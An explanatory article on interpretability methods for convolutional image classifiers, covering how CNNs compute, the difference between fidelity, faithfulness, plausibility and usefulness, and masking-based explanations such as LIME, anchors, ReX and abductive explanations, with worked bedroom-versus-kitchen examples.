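# Heuristic explanations of convolutional network predictions and how to test them

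## What a convolutional classifier computes and what an explanation of it could be

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that assigns an image to one of several classes, such as "bedroom" or "kitchen". It slides small grids of numbers over the image, layer after layer, and turns the results into one score per class. A training procedure automatically adjusts those numbers on thousands of labelled photographs until the scores are mostly right. The resulting program can be accurate but very hard to read, so researchers have built methods that attach a short reason to a prediction. Such a human-readable reason is called a rationale, whether or not it is true of the network.

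Most rationales are heuristic in the everyday sense, because they leave out nearly all of the arithmetic so that a person can understand them. The phrase "heuristic explanation" also has a technical sense from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explanations written in mathematics instead of natural language. It builds on *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the basic method: assuming that the parts of a calculation are independent, estimating the result, and updating the estimate as dependencies are found. For example, if two quantities inside a network are each high on half of all images, the first estimate is that both are high on a quarter of them. If the two are then found to rise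 together, the estimate goes up.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with one value per pixel in each grid. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) uses AlexNet, an early and influential CNN, as a worked example. AlexNet takes an image 224 pixels on each side, or 150,528 numbers.

A filter, which many papers call a kernel, is a small grid of weights. A greyscale image is a single grid of pixels, so a three-by-three filter covers nine pixels at each position. The network multiplies each pixel's value by the weight over it and adds up the nine products.

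```
 pixels         filter
 1  1  9       -1  0  1
 1  1  9       -1  0  1
 1  1  9       -1  0  1
```

Each row contributes (1 × −1) + (1 × 0) + (9 × 1) = 8, so the three rows sum to 24. On an evenly grey patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. With the bright column on the left instead of the right, the sum is −24. This filter therefore measures one local pattern, a vertical edge whose bright side is on the right. Real filters usually add a learned constant, the bias, which is 0 here.

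The filter then moves along by one pixel and repeats the sum with the same weights. Suppose the patch belongs to a five-by-five image in which every row is 1, 1, 1, 9, 9. The filter fits into three positions across and three down, and every row of results is 0, 24, 24. This grid of results is the filter's feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position in this image. Because the weights are the same at every position, the filter detects the edge wherever it lies. For a colour image, the filter has 27 weights, nine for each colour, and still produces one number per position.

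Two operations usually follow. One replaces every negative response with 0. The other, max pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. If the neighbourhoods are two by two and overlap, the feature map above shrinks to four values, all 24. The pooled map still shows that an edge is present but no longer shows its exact column.

The second layer's filters take the first layer's feature maps as input instead of colours. A three-by-three filter in the second layer draws on a five-by-five patch of the original pixels, and it can combine a vertical and a horizontal edge into a corner. AlexNet has 64 filters in its first layer and 192 in its second. Each second-layer filter has 1,600 weights, 25 for every incoming map. Five such layers turn the image into 256 feature maps of six by six values, or 9,216 numbers. In the last layers, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs,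 so there are no sliding filters. These layers turn the 9,216 numbers into 4,096, then another 4,096, and finally 1,000 class scores, one for each category AlexNet can assign.

A network that separates bedrooms from kitchens needs only two scores. The usual way to turn scores into probabilities is to raise *e* to each score and divide each result by their sum. Scores of 2.0 for bedroom and 0.5 for kitchen give 7.39 and 1.65, so the probability of bedroom is about 0.82.

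Every part of this computation can be inspected and each step is simple, but the number of parameters makes the whole hard to understand. Fong puts AlexNet at around 61 million and concludes that nobody can understand such a model by examining them. Standard training also rewards only correct labels, so a filter in a late layer may respond to beds, or to some mixture of fabric, shadow and skirting board that has no name.

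### What would make a rule true of the network

The bedroom-and-kitchen network can serve as a running example, with the rationale that an image is a bedroom if it shows a bed and a pillow and no sink. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives this rule to illustrate what researchers can extract from a CNN's filters. The rule describes rooms reasonably well, but anyone can check it against photographs without running a network, and the result would be the same whatever the network computed.

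Two invented networks show what is missing. In network A, three late feature maps respond to beds, pillows and sinks, with a strength near 1 when the object is in the picture and 0 when it is not. The final layer computes

2 × bed + 2 × pillow − 3 × sink − 3

and the label is "bedroom" when the result is above zero. A bed and a pillow give 1. A bed alone gives −1, and a bed, a pillow and a sink together give −2. Network B has a map that responds to warm lamplight, and its final layer computes 4 × lamplight − 2. In the training photographs, as it happens, every bedroom is lamplit and every kitchen has white ceiling lights. Both networks label every training photograph correctly. The rule is true of A and false of B, and a photograph of a bedroom in daylight brings the difference out: A's result is 1, B's is −2, and B labels the room a kitchen.

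For the rule to be true of a network, then, something inside the network has to track beds, pillows and sinks, and the label has to depend on it in the way the rule states. The first condition can hold without the second. Network B could well contain a map that responds to beds but has no weight in the final sum. Sawant and Krejčí raise this problem for linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers fit to a network's internal values. They point out that a probe can detect information without explaining how the model uses it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on models that combine images and text, similarly warns that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct and still misdescribe a model that reached the same conclusion by another route.

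Even for network A, the rule is a rounded approximation of the arithmetic. If a bed and a pillow are both half in shadow and each produces a response of 0.7, the sum is −0.2 and the network labels the image "kitchen", although both objects are there.

The bedroom rule is a global rationale because it concerns the network's behaviour on a whole class or dataset. A local rationale concerns one prediction, and it can differ from the global one. Suppose a wardrobe hides most of the bed in a photograph, so that the bed response is 0.3, while a heap of cushions raises the pillow response to 1.5. Network A's sum is 0.6 and the label is "bedroom". The correct local rationale is that an unusually strong pillow response made up for a weak bed response, and nobody could have inferred this from the global rule. Some methods supply both kinds of rationale from one source. For example, *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar,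 Wang and Gupta, 2024) offers an ordered list of rules as the global explanation and justifies a single label by the rule that applied to that image.

Their work can also be used either to explain a finished network or to build a readable one. The rules can serve as an approximate description of the original CNN, or they can replace every layer after the last convolution, which makes a new model whose final step is the list of rules itself. On photographs of bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the original network labelled 94% correctly and the version with rules 84%.

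Some researchers prefer to build readable models from the start because they expect the explanations to be more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language-processing models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any explanation added afterwards. They give the example of attention, a component that some researchers treated as readable by design until later work cast doubt on it. The same caution applies to the filter names in the bedroom case, because a list of rules may state exactly which filters matter, but calling one of them "bed" is still somebody's interpretation.

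### Fidelity, faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Four properties of a rationale are easy to confuse, and researchers do not name them consistently. Jacovi and Goldberg list nearly a dozen terms used for roughly the same idea.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a rule set, or any other stand-in model, gives the same output as the network. Padalkar and colleagues report 0.85 for their rules on the three kinds of room, so the rules and the network disagree on about 15 of every 100 photographs. Accuracy, by contrast, compares labels with what the rooms really are. Faithfulness is whether a rationale correctly identifies what the network used. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale looks to a person. It varies from person to person, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) ties it to the user's knowledge and biases.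 Usefulness is whether people do a stated task better with the rationale than without it. In the example task used here, a clerk at a property website has to decide, before opening the photographs, which of the bedroom network's labels to check by hand.

An explanation that is only plausible is the easiest kind to produce. Suppose we attach the bedroom rule to network B and run B on daylit homes. People find the rule convincing because it describes bedrooms well. But B now labels nearly everything a kitchen, so the rule's fidelity is poor, and beds were never part of the sum B computes. The rule doesn't help the clerk either, because the same reason accompanies every bedroom label, right or wrong.

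The rule for the lamplit photographs could instead have a single odd condition, labeling an image a bedroom if its file is smaller than 90 kilobytes. Dim pictures often compress well, so in some collections this rule could reproduce B's label every time. Its fidelity would then be perfect, but it would clearly be unfaithful, since the network receives pixels and never a file size. It would also persuade nobody and give the clerk only a label that the clerk already has.

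An explanation can be faithful without having the other properties. With the object names removed, the explanation for the photograph of the wardrobe and cushions could be "map 12 responded at 1.5, which outweighed a weak map 54". This is exactly what happened in network A, but a clerk cannot understand it and has no reason to find it convincing. As a general rule ("bedroom if map 12 reaches 1.5"), it would exclude all the ordinary bedrooms, whose pillow response stays near 1.

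An explanation can be useful without being convincing or true of the model, but examples have to be contrived. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with the highlights, although these have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The highlights do at least look more sensible when the model is right. A system that explains bedroom labels could be useful without even that advantage. It could print "bedroom if there is a ceiling" when the two class scores are far apart and "bedroom if there is a floor" when they are close. Neither reason is convincing or true of the network, and as rules both would label the kitchens as bedrooms. Yet a clerk who notices the pattern will check the "floor" labels first and catch more mistakes.

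These properties also need different evidence. User studies can measure plausibility and usefulness, and fidelity can be measured by counting. Faithfulness is harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

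High fidelity does not by itself establish that a rule set is faithful to the network. If the two give different labels, the rule set is wrong about the network at least on those images. But inferring faithfulness from matching labels requires the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind many existing tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Networks A and B violate this assumption on the lamplit photographs, where they agree on every label and share no part of their reasoning. High fidelity on one collection of images is thus fairly weak evidence about what the network used, and it becomes stronger when the collection includes images on which rival reasons would lead to different labels.

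Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any rationale will be faithful without exception, because a simplification loses information and there will always be inputs on which the lost information matters. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a rationale can be faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of the input space. The bedroom rule might be quite faithful to network A on well-lit photographs of whole rooms but misleading on close-ups. This standard seems more workable, though someone still has to decide how faithful a rationale needs to be.

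### When a convincing reason is false

The distinction matters in practice because a classifier can often reach the right answer in more than one way. Padalkar and Gupta (2023), in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that a CNN's predictions may rest on concepts that mean something to people or on coincidental correlations in its data. Lamplight is one such correlation. Zhou (2023), in *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, describes a more serious one. In the United States, past discrimination has left race strongly correlated with the refusal of loans, and a model trained on past lending decisions could learn simply to refuse African American applicants. A reviewer would probably approve a rationale for such a model that mentioned income and savings, even though the model had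 used race.

With no rationale, the reviewer would at least know that the question was open. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their courtroom example is hypothetical, but it relies on people's ordinary tendency to stop looking once they have a reason that satisfies them.

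A false reason also misdirects repairs. Padalkar and colleagues hope that experts will read the extracted rules, notice a bias, and suggest changes to the training data. But an expert who reads the bedroom rule for network B will find nothing to object to. If B mislabels bedrooms, an expert relying on that rule would sensibly collect more pictures of beds and pillows, and if those are also lamplit, retraining won't correct the fault. Fixing B requires photographs of bedrooms in daylight, and the rule gives no reason to collect them.

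## Rules about which parts of the image are enough

An expert who distrusts the bedroom rule can test it without looking inside the network. The expert covers part of a photograph, runs the network again and checks the label. If only the bed and the pillow remain visible and the label is still "bedroom", those two patches were in some sense enough. Such explanations need only the network's outputs, so they also work on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

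Whether a part of the image is enough can depend on how the rest is covered. A CNN takes a full grid of numbers, so every hidden pixel needs a masking value, which might be black, grey, a blur or part of another image. Network A computes 2 × bed + 2 × pillow − 3 × sink − 3. It labels the image "bedroom" if the bed and the pillow are visible and the rest is black, but "kitchen" if the same two patches sit in a photograph of a kitchen with a sink. Network B, which responds only to lamplight, may output the label "bedroom" even when every original pixel is hidden, if the masking colour is a warm beige.

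A claim that part of an image is enough for the network to make its prediction means little unless it specifies what replaces the rest. Published methods use one fixed value, several values, a random sample, or every possible image. A claim that covers more replacements is generally stronger but much harder to check.

### Weighing the regions with LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is a well-known method that hides parts of an image, although it stops short of identifying what is enough. As Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, LIME samples the neighbourhood of an input and fits a simple model to the network's behaviour there. On an image, a segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into superpixels, which are clusters of connected pixels with similar colour, brightness or texture. LIME then makes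 many copies of the picture, masks a random selection of superpixels in each, and records the network's output for every copy. Finally, it chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σⱼ πⱼ (f(zⱼ) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢ zⱼᵢ)²

Here zⱼᵢ is 1 if copy *j* shows superpixel *i* and 0 if it hides it, f(zⱼ) is the network's output for the class, and πⱼ is larger for copies that resemble the original. Users normally see the weights as a heatmap.

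These weights don't show which combinations of superpixels keep the label. Suppose a photograph has three superpixels (bed, pillow and window) and *f* is 1 for "bedroom" and 0 for "kitchen". One network predicts "bedroom" only when the bed and the pillow are both visible, and another predicts it when at least one of them is. If all eight maskings count equally, the fitted weights for both networks are 0.5 for the bed, 0.5 for the pillow and 0 for the window. Only the constant w₀ differs (−0.25 for the first network and 0.25 for the second), and a heatmap doesn't show the constant. LIME normally fits a class probability, which changes less abruptly than a label, but a linear fit still averages over combinations in this way.

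The segmentation also limits the result, because LIME never refines it. If a superpixel is too large, the explanation includes pixels that had no influence. Chockler and colleagues cite work on brain scans in which LIME performed poorly because the segmentation was medically meaningless. The masked copies also look unlike real photographs, which attackers can exploit to fool the method.

### One masking value

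*Logic Rule Guided Attribution with Dynamic Ablation* (An, Lai and Han, 2022) turns the masking test into an explicit rule that if certain parts of the image are present, then the label is *y*. The program keeps the pixels inside a few circles, four by default, and blacks out the rest. At each of 500 steps, it moves and resizes the circles at random. If the network still gives the original label, the program keeps the change and reduces the total area by 5%. Otherwise, it discards the change.

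An and colleagues tested five CNNs on 500 photographs that all five labelled correctly, taken from ImageNet, a large benchmark with 1,000 classes. ResNet50, a 50-layer network, needed 3.5% of the pixels on average, and the older AlexNet needed 11.7%. They conclude that more complex networks need less information. The averages depend on the choice of photographs, though. With the same settings, ResNet50 needed about 9.4% on randomly chosen ones. In a photograph labelled "miniskirt", the important region showed the woman's legs rather than the skirt. The rule as written claims too much, because the same parts could appear in countless images and the program tested them only against a black background.

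*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives a more careful formulation, based on the theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event caused another. It defines an explanation relative to a set of contexts, which are the circumstances someone is prepared to consider. In its example of a forest fire with several arsonists, one dropped match burns the forest down in some contexts, and in another it takes two. For an image, the contexts can be different ways of filling in the hidden part. An explanation has to produce the label in every context in the set, and at least one piece of it has to belong to an actual cause of the label. No smaller selection may meet both conditions.

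Chockler and Halpern prove that the condition about an actual cause follows from the others if, among other things, the variables are causally independent. For pixels, this means that changing one does not change the rest. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, since an ear usually appears near an eye, but they don't cause one another. Chockler and colleagues defend the assumption of independence by pointing out that an object in front of the camera's subject hides some pixels and leaves the others unchanged.

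Their own definition then uses the narrowest possible set of contexts, a single fully masked image. A set *S* of pixels from image *x* is a minimal sufficient set for a network if

- the network gives *x* its original label when every pixel outside *S* has the masking value, and
- no smaller set contained in *S* has this property.

Under the definition, the explanation is the empty set if the network gives the fully masked image the same label as the photograph. The paper acknowledges this odd consequence. It would occur for network B with the beige masking value.

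Finding an exact minimal set is intractable. An image 224 pixels on each side has 50,176 pixels and so 2^50,176 possible subsets. Chockler and colleagues therefore wrote a program, ReX, that finds approximate ones:

1. ReX cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. There are 15 combinations with at least one rectangle visible, and one of these is the original image.
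2. It gives each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other rectangles one has to mask before masking this one changes the label.
3. It cuts the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If the label needs two rectangles together, ReX holds one at its original values while cutting up the other, and then swaps them. It stops when a piece has fewer than ten pixels or when all four pieces are equally responsible.
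4. It repeats the whole procedure from new random partitions, 20 in the default setting. It spreads each piece's responsibility evenly over its pixels and averages the results, which gives a ranking of all the pixels.
5. Starting from the fully masked image, it restores pixels in the order of the ranking until the original label returns.

For example, if masking the rectangle with the bed changes the label, *k* is 0 and the responsibility is 1. If there is a second bed in another rectangle and either bed keeps the label, masking one changes the label only after the other is masked, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2. The paper's formal definition instead makes a pixel's responsibility one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, so two rectangles that are enough only together score 1/2 each. The paper's illustration of such a pair also uses 1/2, but the formula with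 *k* would give each rectangle 1, since masking either changes the label immediately. The discrepancy could affect the ranking but not the final check, because ReX runs the network on the pixels it extracts.

The number of random partitions matters a good deal. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, a single partition produced only crude blocks, but after 100 partitions the highest peak lay around the rear tyre. The rear tyre was enough for ResNet50 to label the image "bus", whereas an explanation built on the front tyre also needed a small piece of the rear one. The last step guarantees that the extracted pixels keep the label when all other pixels are set to the chosen masking value. They may not be the fewest possible, because a pixel that ReX restored early may no longer be needed by the end.

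Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on four image collections. The other tools produce rankings or heatmaps instead of sufficient sets, so they applied ReX's fifth step to every tool's output and measured what share of the image the step restored. The table gives the average for five of the tools on ImageNet. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, RISE averages the effects of random masks, and KernelSHAP estimates how much each region contributes to the output.

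| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

The paper's main claim is that explanations average 3 to 5% of the image. This is true for the CNNs ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but not for ViT, a vision transformer, where explanations took up between 14 and 22% depending on the collection. ReX took about six seconds per image, including the extraction, and Grad-CAM about four.

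On the two CNNs, ReX's advantage over Grad-CAM and LIME is consistent but modest, and the measure favours ReX because the other tools weren't designed to rank pixels for this extraction. A second test seems more informative. The researchers pasted black blocks onto photographs in places where they did not change the label. On ResNet50, 97% of the area of ReX's explanations lay outside the blocks, against 85 to 92% for the other tools. The researchers also measured how much of each explanation fell inside outlines that people had drawn around the main object. ReX did far better than Grad-CAM on one collection (64% against 32%) and slightly worse on another (62% against 67%). However, this overlap is mainly evidence of plausibility, because a faithful explanation should fall outside the outline if the network relies on the background.

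### Several maskings and the ladybug case

A sufficient set of pixels can stop being sufficient when more of the original photograph is restored. Kelly and Chockler (2025) give an example in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. ResNet50 labels one of their photographs "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and it gives the same label when everything except a small set of pixels is masked. When they restored a few more pixels, the label became "eft", a young newt. It returned to "ladybug" when the whole photograph was restored. The number of added pixels is 10 in the paper's caption and 20 in its main text.

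Negative weights are enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose network A receives a photograph of a bed, a pillow, a sink and a heap of cushions. With only the bed and the pillow visible, the sum is 1 and the label is "bedroom". Uncovering the sink lowers the sum to −2, so the label becomes "kitchen". Uncovering the cushions then raises the pillow response to, say, 2.5, and the sum is 2 + 5 − 3 − 3 = 1, so the label returns to "bedroom". A classifier is monotonic if restoring original pixels never makes it lose a label in this way, and ordinary image classifiers are not monotonic.

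This is why a set of pixels that is sufficient against one masking value doesn't give an if-then rule. "If these pixels have these values, the label is 'ladybug'" is false, because the image labelled "eft" has the same values at those pixels. The test shows only that the label is "ladybug" if these pixels have these values and every other pixel has the masking value. Exactly one image meets that condition, and it is the masked image, not the photograph that needed explaining.

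Kelly and Chockler define stronger versions. One requires the set to keep the label under every partial masking of the photograph, which would rule out the ladybug set. Another replaces the single masking value with several masking functions, including one that lays the candidate pixels over a different image. Their program checks far fewer cases than the definitions cover. It restores pixels in the order of ReX's ranking. At each step, it tests the resulting image and the complementary image, in which those same pixels are masked. Their experiments always used a masking value of 0.

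Changing the masking value matters because no value is neutral. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review of its own work, a team from Oregon State University warns that black or grey patches create boundaries that a CNN treats as features. The team prefers a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, but too little blurring leaves information about the object behind. They therefore check that the network's confidence in the class is close to zero on the blurred copy alone. This check prevents leftover information from making an insufficient set look sufficient, but the method still tests the set against only one background.

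### A random sample of replacements

The anchors method searches for if-then rules that hold with a stated rate of exceptions. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes them as high-precision rules that give locally "sufficient" conditions for a prediction. The documentation of Alibi, a software package that includes the method, contrasts it with LIME using a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight in one sentence and a negative weight in another, so a reader can't tell where either weight applies. An anchor would combine "not" with "bad" for a positive review, or with "good" for a negative one.

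Two quantities describe an anchor *A* for an input *x*. Both refer to altered inputs *z*, which a sampling procedure generates from *x*:

precision(*A*) = P( f(*z*) = f(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A* )

coverage(*A*) = P( *z* satisfies *A* )

A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that keep the original label, and its coverage is the share of all sampled inputs that satisfy it. The program can only estimate precision from samples, so it searches for a rule that meets a threshold τ with high probability, P( precision(*A*) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ. Among the rules that qualify, it chooses the one with the greatest coverage. The search starts from an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, drawing more samples for candidates it cannot yet distinguish.

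Suppose a bedroom photograph has ten superpixels, and the sampler keeps each one with probability 1/2 and otherwise fills it from another photograph. The candidate rule requires the bed and pillow superpixels to be unchanged. If 960 of 1,000 sampled images that satisfy the rule keep the label "bedroom", the estimated precision is 0.96, with a standard error of about 0.006. The rule easily passes a threshold of 0.90. A threshold of 0.95 is borderline at the usual 95% confidence, so the program would draw more samples. With 96 successes out of 100, the estimate would be the same, but the lower confidence limit would be about 0.93. The rule's coverage is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, and adding the lamp superpixel to the rule would halve it.

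The remaining 4% may follow a pattern. All 40 failures could be images in which the sampler inserted a sink, in which case the rule would fail almost every time a sink was visible. If the sampler used photographs of landscapes instead, the same rule might have a precision of nearly 1, and with photographs of kitchens it could be close to 0. Precision therefore depends on the rule, the network and the sampler, so a figure such as 0.96 is hard to interpret without a description of the sampler.

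Image rules also have a problem with coverage. A rule that requires the exact pixels of this bed covers only altered copies of the same photograph, whereas a rule about the words "not" and "bad" can apply to new sentences. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchors let people predict a model's behaviour on unseen cases more precisely and with less effort than linear explanations did. Pixel rules seem unlikely to help in the same way unless people translate the patches into words such as "bed", and the method doesn't test those words.

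### Every possible image

The strongest answer allows no exceptions. An abductive explanation, which logicians also call a prime implicant, is a minimal set *S* of features such that

for every possible input *z*: if *zᵢ* = *xᵢ* for all *i* in *S*, then f(*z*) = f(*x*)

Network A gives a small example if each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). In a photograph with a bed, a pillow and no sink, masking everything but the bed and the pillow keeps the label, so these two features are sufficient against a masking value that contains no sink. They are not an abductive explanation, because the network outputs −2 for an input that also has a sink. The abductive explanation must also fix the absence of a sink. This gives the original bedroom rule, which holds for this network without exception.

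The logical approach also includes contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can be given new values to change the label while all other features stay the same. The same photograph has three, because removing the bed, removing the pillow or adding a sink would each change the label to "kitchen".

The example is easy because there are only eight possible inputs. A photograph with just 1,000 unfixed pixels, each with about 16.8 million possible colours, has more variants than any program could try. One counterexample refutes a proposed explanation, but confirming it requires showing that no counterexample exists. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a set is an abductive explanation is co-NP-complete, which means, roughly, that no efficient general method is known or expected. Some simple models avoid this difficulty. In a linear model, it is enough to test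 the single case where every unfixed feature has its least favourable value. CNNs are neither linear nor monotonic, so Kelly and Chockler consider logic-based methods unsuitable for image classifiers.

Verification software can partly solve this problem. It expresses the network's arithmetic as a set of constraints and searches for an input that keeps the chosen pixels but changes the label. If the software proves that no such input exists, the explanation holds for the whole range it searched. The computation needed rises steeply with the size of the network, so these studies usually use small CNNs and small images, and let each unfixed pixel move only slightly from its original value. The guarantee is exact, but it covers only small changes, such as a slightly darker wall behind the bed, and not larger ones, such as a sink in front of it.

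Explanations with stronger guarantees also tend to be larger. "No sink" is one feature for network A, but in terms of pixels it involves every place a sink could appear. An abductive explanation of an ordinary photograph might therefore include most of the image, and a person might learn very little from it.

Kelly and Chockler also prove that causal and abductive explanations are equivalent under certain conditions, so the result doesn't contradict their ladybug example. The proof concerns sufficient explanations over many contexts and takes every possible input as a context. It also treats the features as causally independent and the network as a single step from features to label. The equivalence no longer holds if the only context is a fully masked image. ReX and the programs built on it test a limited number of maskings with a fixed value, so their results don't have the logical guarantee,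 although the paper's abstract could easily suggest otherwise.

### Necessary sets, complete sets and alternatives

The masking test can also be reversed to find a necessary set, which is a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the label while the rest of the photograph stays visible. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary, so its pixels keep the label on their own and masking them changes it. When Kelly and Chockler removed the complete set from the ladybug photograph, ResNet50 labelled the remainder "leaf beetle". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the complete set covered the muzzle, and the label without it was "guenon", another monkey. Apparently the rest of the picture was enough to indicate a monkey, but the muzzle was needed to tell which kind.

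A small part of an image can be enough to keep the network's label but not its confidence. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The very small sufficient set got the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest score among 1,000 classes. The complete set raised the confidence to about 0.76, above that of the full photograph. To reproduce the original 0.6, the program had to include 82% of the image, and the extra pixels brought the confidence down. Across three networks, ReX's sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, whereas sets that also matched the original confidence averaged about 53%. Much of the image outside a sufficient set therefore still affects the output, although the 4% figure alone would suggest that the networks ignore nearly all of it.

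A photograph can also contain several separate sufficient sets. The Oregon State team divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. For about 80% of the photographs, a set covering no more than a fifth of the image was enough. About 30% had more than one such set, even though the team allowed any two sets to share at most one patch.

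The team presents these combinations as a structured attention graph, a diagram that also shows how the network's confidence falls when one or two patches are missing. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, people who saw the graphs predicted the network's behaviour on partly covered images with 86% accuracy, compared with 57% without an explanation. They took about 70% longer than people who saw heatmaps. A single heatmap did not help significantly, perhaps because it drew attention to one explanation when there were several.

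In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) avoid the fixed grid by moving a circular window over ReX's map of responsibility. They found at least two separate sufficient sets in about 48% of ImageNet photographs when each set had to keep 90% of ResNet50's original confidence, and in about 92% without that condition. They criticise structured attention graphs for accepting patches even when another class scores higher. With a very low threshold, the method accepted one set as an explanation for a label that ranked 831st. However, 94% of its ImageNet explanations concerned the top label at the normal 90% threshold, so the criticism applies mainly to a setting the method's designers did not choose.

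One of their examples shows why the alternatives matter. ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the sufficient sets contain part of the racket. A third contains part of the player's shorts and produces the label with slightly more confidence (0.25 against about 0.23). Anyone who saw only the first set would reasonably conclude that the network had recognised the racket.

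An image can have a very large number of overlapping minimal sufficient sets. Chockler and colleagues describe a classifier that gives one label whenever at least half the pixels are green. If the image is entirely green, any half of its pixels is a minimal sufficient set. Even a ten-pixel image would have 252 of these sets, the most possible for an image of that size.

A sufficient set of pixels need not be necessary, because an image may contain other sufficient sets. If two sufficient sets share no pixels, a monotonic classifier will keep the label when either one is removed. A necessary set for that classifier must include at least one pixel from every sufficient set. Tests that score a heatmap by how quickly confidence falls when its top pixels are deleted therefore penalise a correct map of a photograph with several explanations.

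### Sufficient pixels that mean nothing to people

Legs and shorts are poor reasons for a label, but people can recognise them. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports sufficient sets with no recognisable content. It defines overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to people. Most of its detailed results come from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 1,024-pixel photographs in ten classes.

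Their procedure looks for a minimal set of pixels *S* such that f_c(x_S) ≥ τ, where f_c is the network's confidence in class *c*, x_S is the image with every pixel outside *S* replaced by the average value across the dataset, and τ is a threshold. It repeatedly masks whichever pixel reduces the confidence least, so the pixels that contribute most to the confidence remain until the end. Testing every pixel at every step would take too long for the larger ImageNet photographs, so they used gradients, which estimate how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, and masked many pixels at a time.

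With a confidence threshold of 99%, the average sufficient set in CIFAR-10 was smaller than 5% of the image. The researchers then kept 5% of the pixels in every test image, or about 51 pixels. One type of network classified 92.5% of the images correctly in both their full and reduced forms. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the full images. Four people tried to classify 100 of the reduced images, and the researchers report that they could not make out meaningful features at the 5% level.

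The researchers also trained new networks on only the reduced images. These networks lost little accuracy on reduced test images, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry valid statistical signals that the benchmark happens to contain. That conclusion may be too strong, because the pattern of surviving pixels could itself reveal the label. The program selected those pixels using a network that had already processed the whole photograph and assigned it a label. Good accuracy after retraining therefore shows that the reduced images contain information about the class, but not that all of this information was in those pixels before the selection.

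Another reason for doubt is that the reduced images work poorly on other networks. A ResNet18 network correctly labelled 94.8% of the reduced images that the program had selected for it. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but a different random start, correctly labelled only 25.8% of the same images. Two networks of other designs scored 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that a network could learn many different statistical patterns from the benchmark. The result could also arise if the search exploited quirks in one network's response to nearly blank images, which were not in its training data. The Oregon State team met a similar problem when it searched for detailed masks. Some masks changed the output by breaking up features, much as an adversarial attack does, and revealed little about the network's behaviour on natural photographs.

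Carter and colleagues argue that these sets are good explanations of a bad classifier rather than bad explanations. In their view, a method for finding faults should show what the network uses, without favouring what people expect to see. They are right that a set's strangeness alone doesn't make it a bad explanation. Whether a reason must make sense to people in order to explain anything is a separate dispute. But the masking test shows only that the network gives a certain label to a nearly blank image. It doesn't show that the network relied on those 51 pixels in the full photograph, and the ladybug case shows how much can change between the two images.

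The further claim is easier to establish when people can add or remove the suspicious region. The Oregon State team trained a CNN to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and its heatmaps sometimes pointed to printed characters in the corner of the image. The team confirmed that for some patients the characters alone were enough for a positive result, even with the chest blurred. When the team removed the characters from the data and trained new networks, these generalised significantly better. Here the explanation was surprising and the classifier was clearly at fault. Scattered pixels can't be tested as directly, because nobody can take an ordinary photograph without them.

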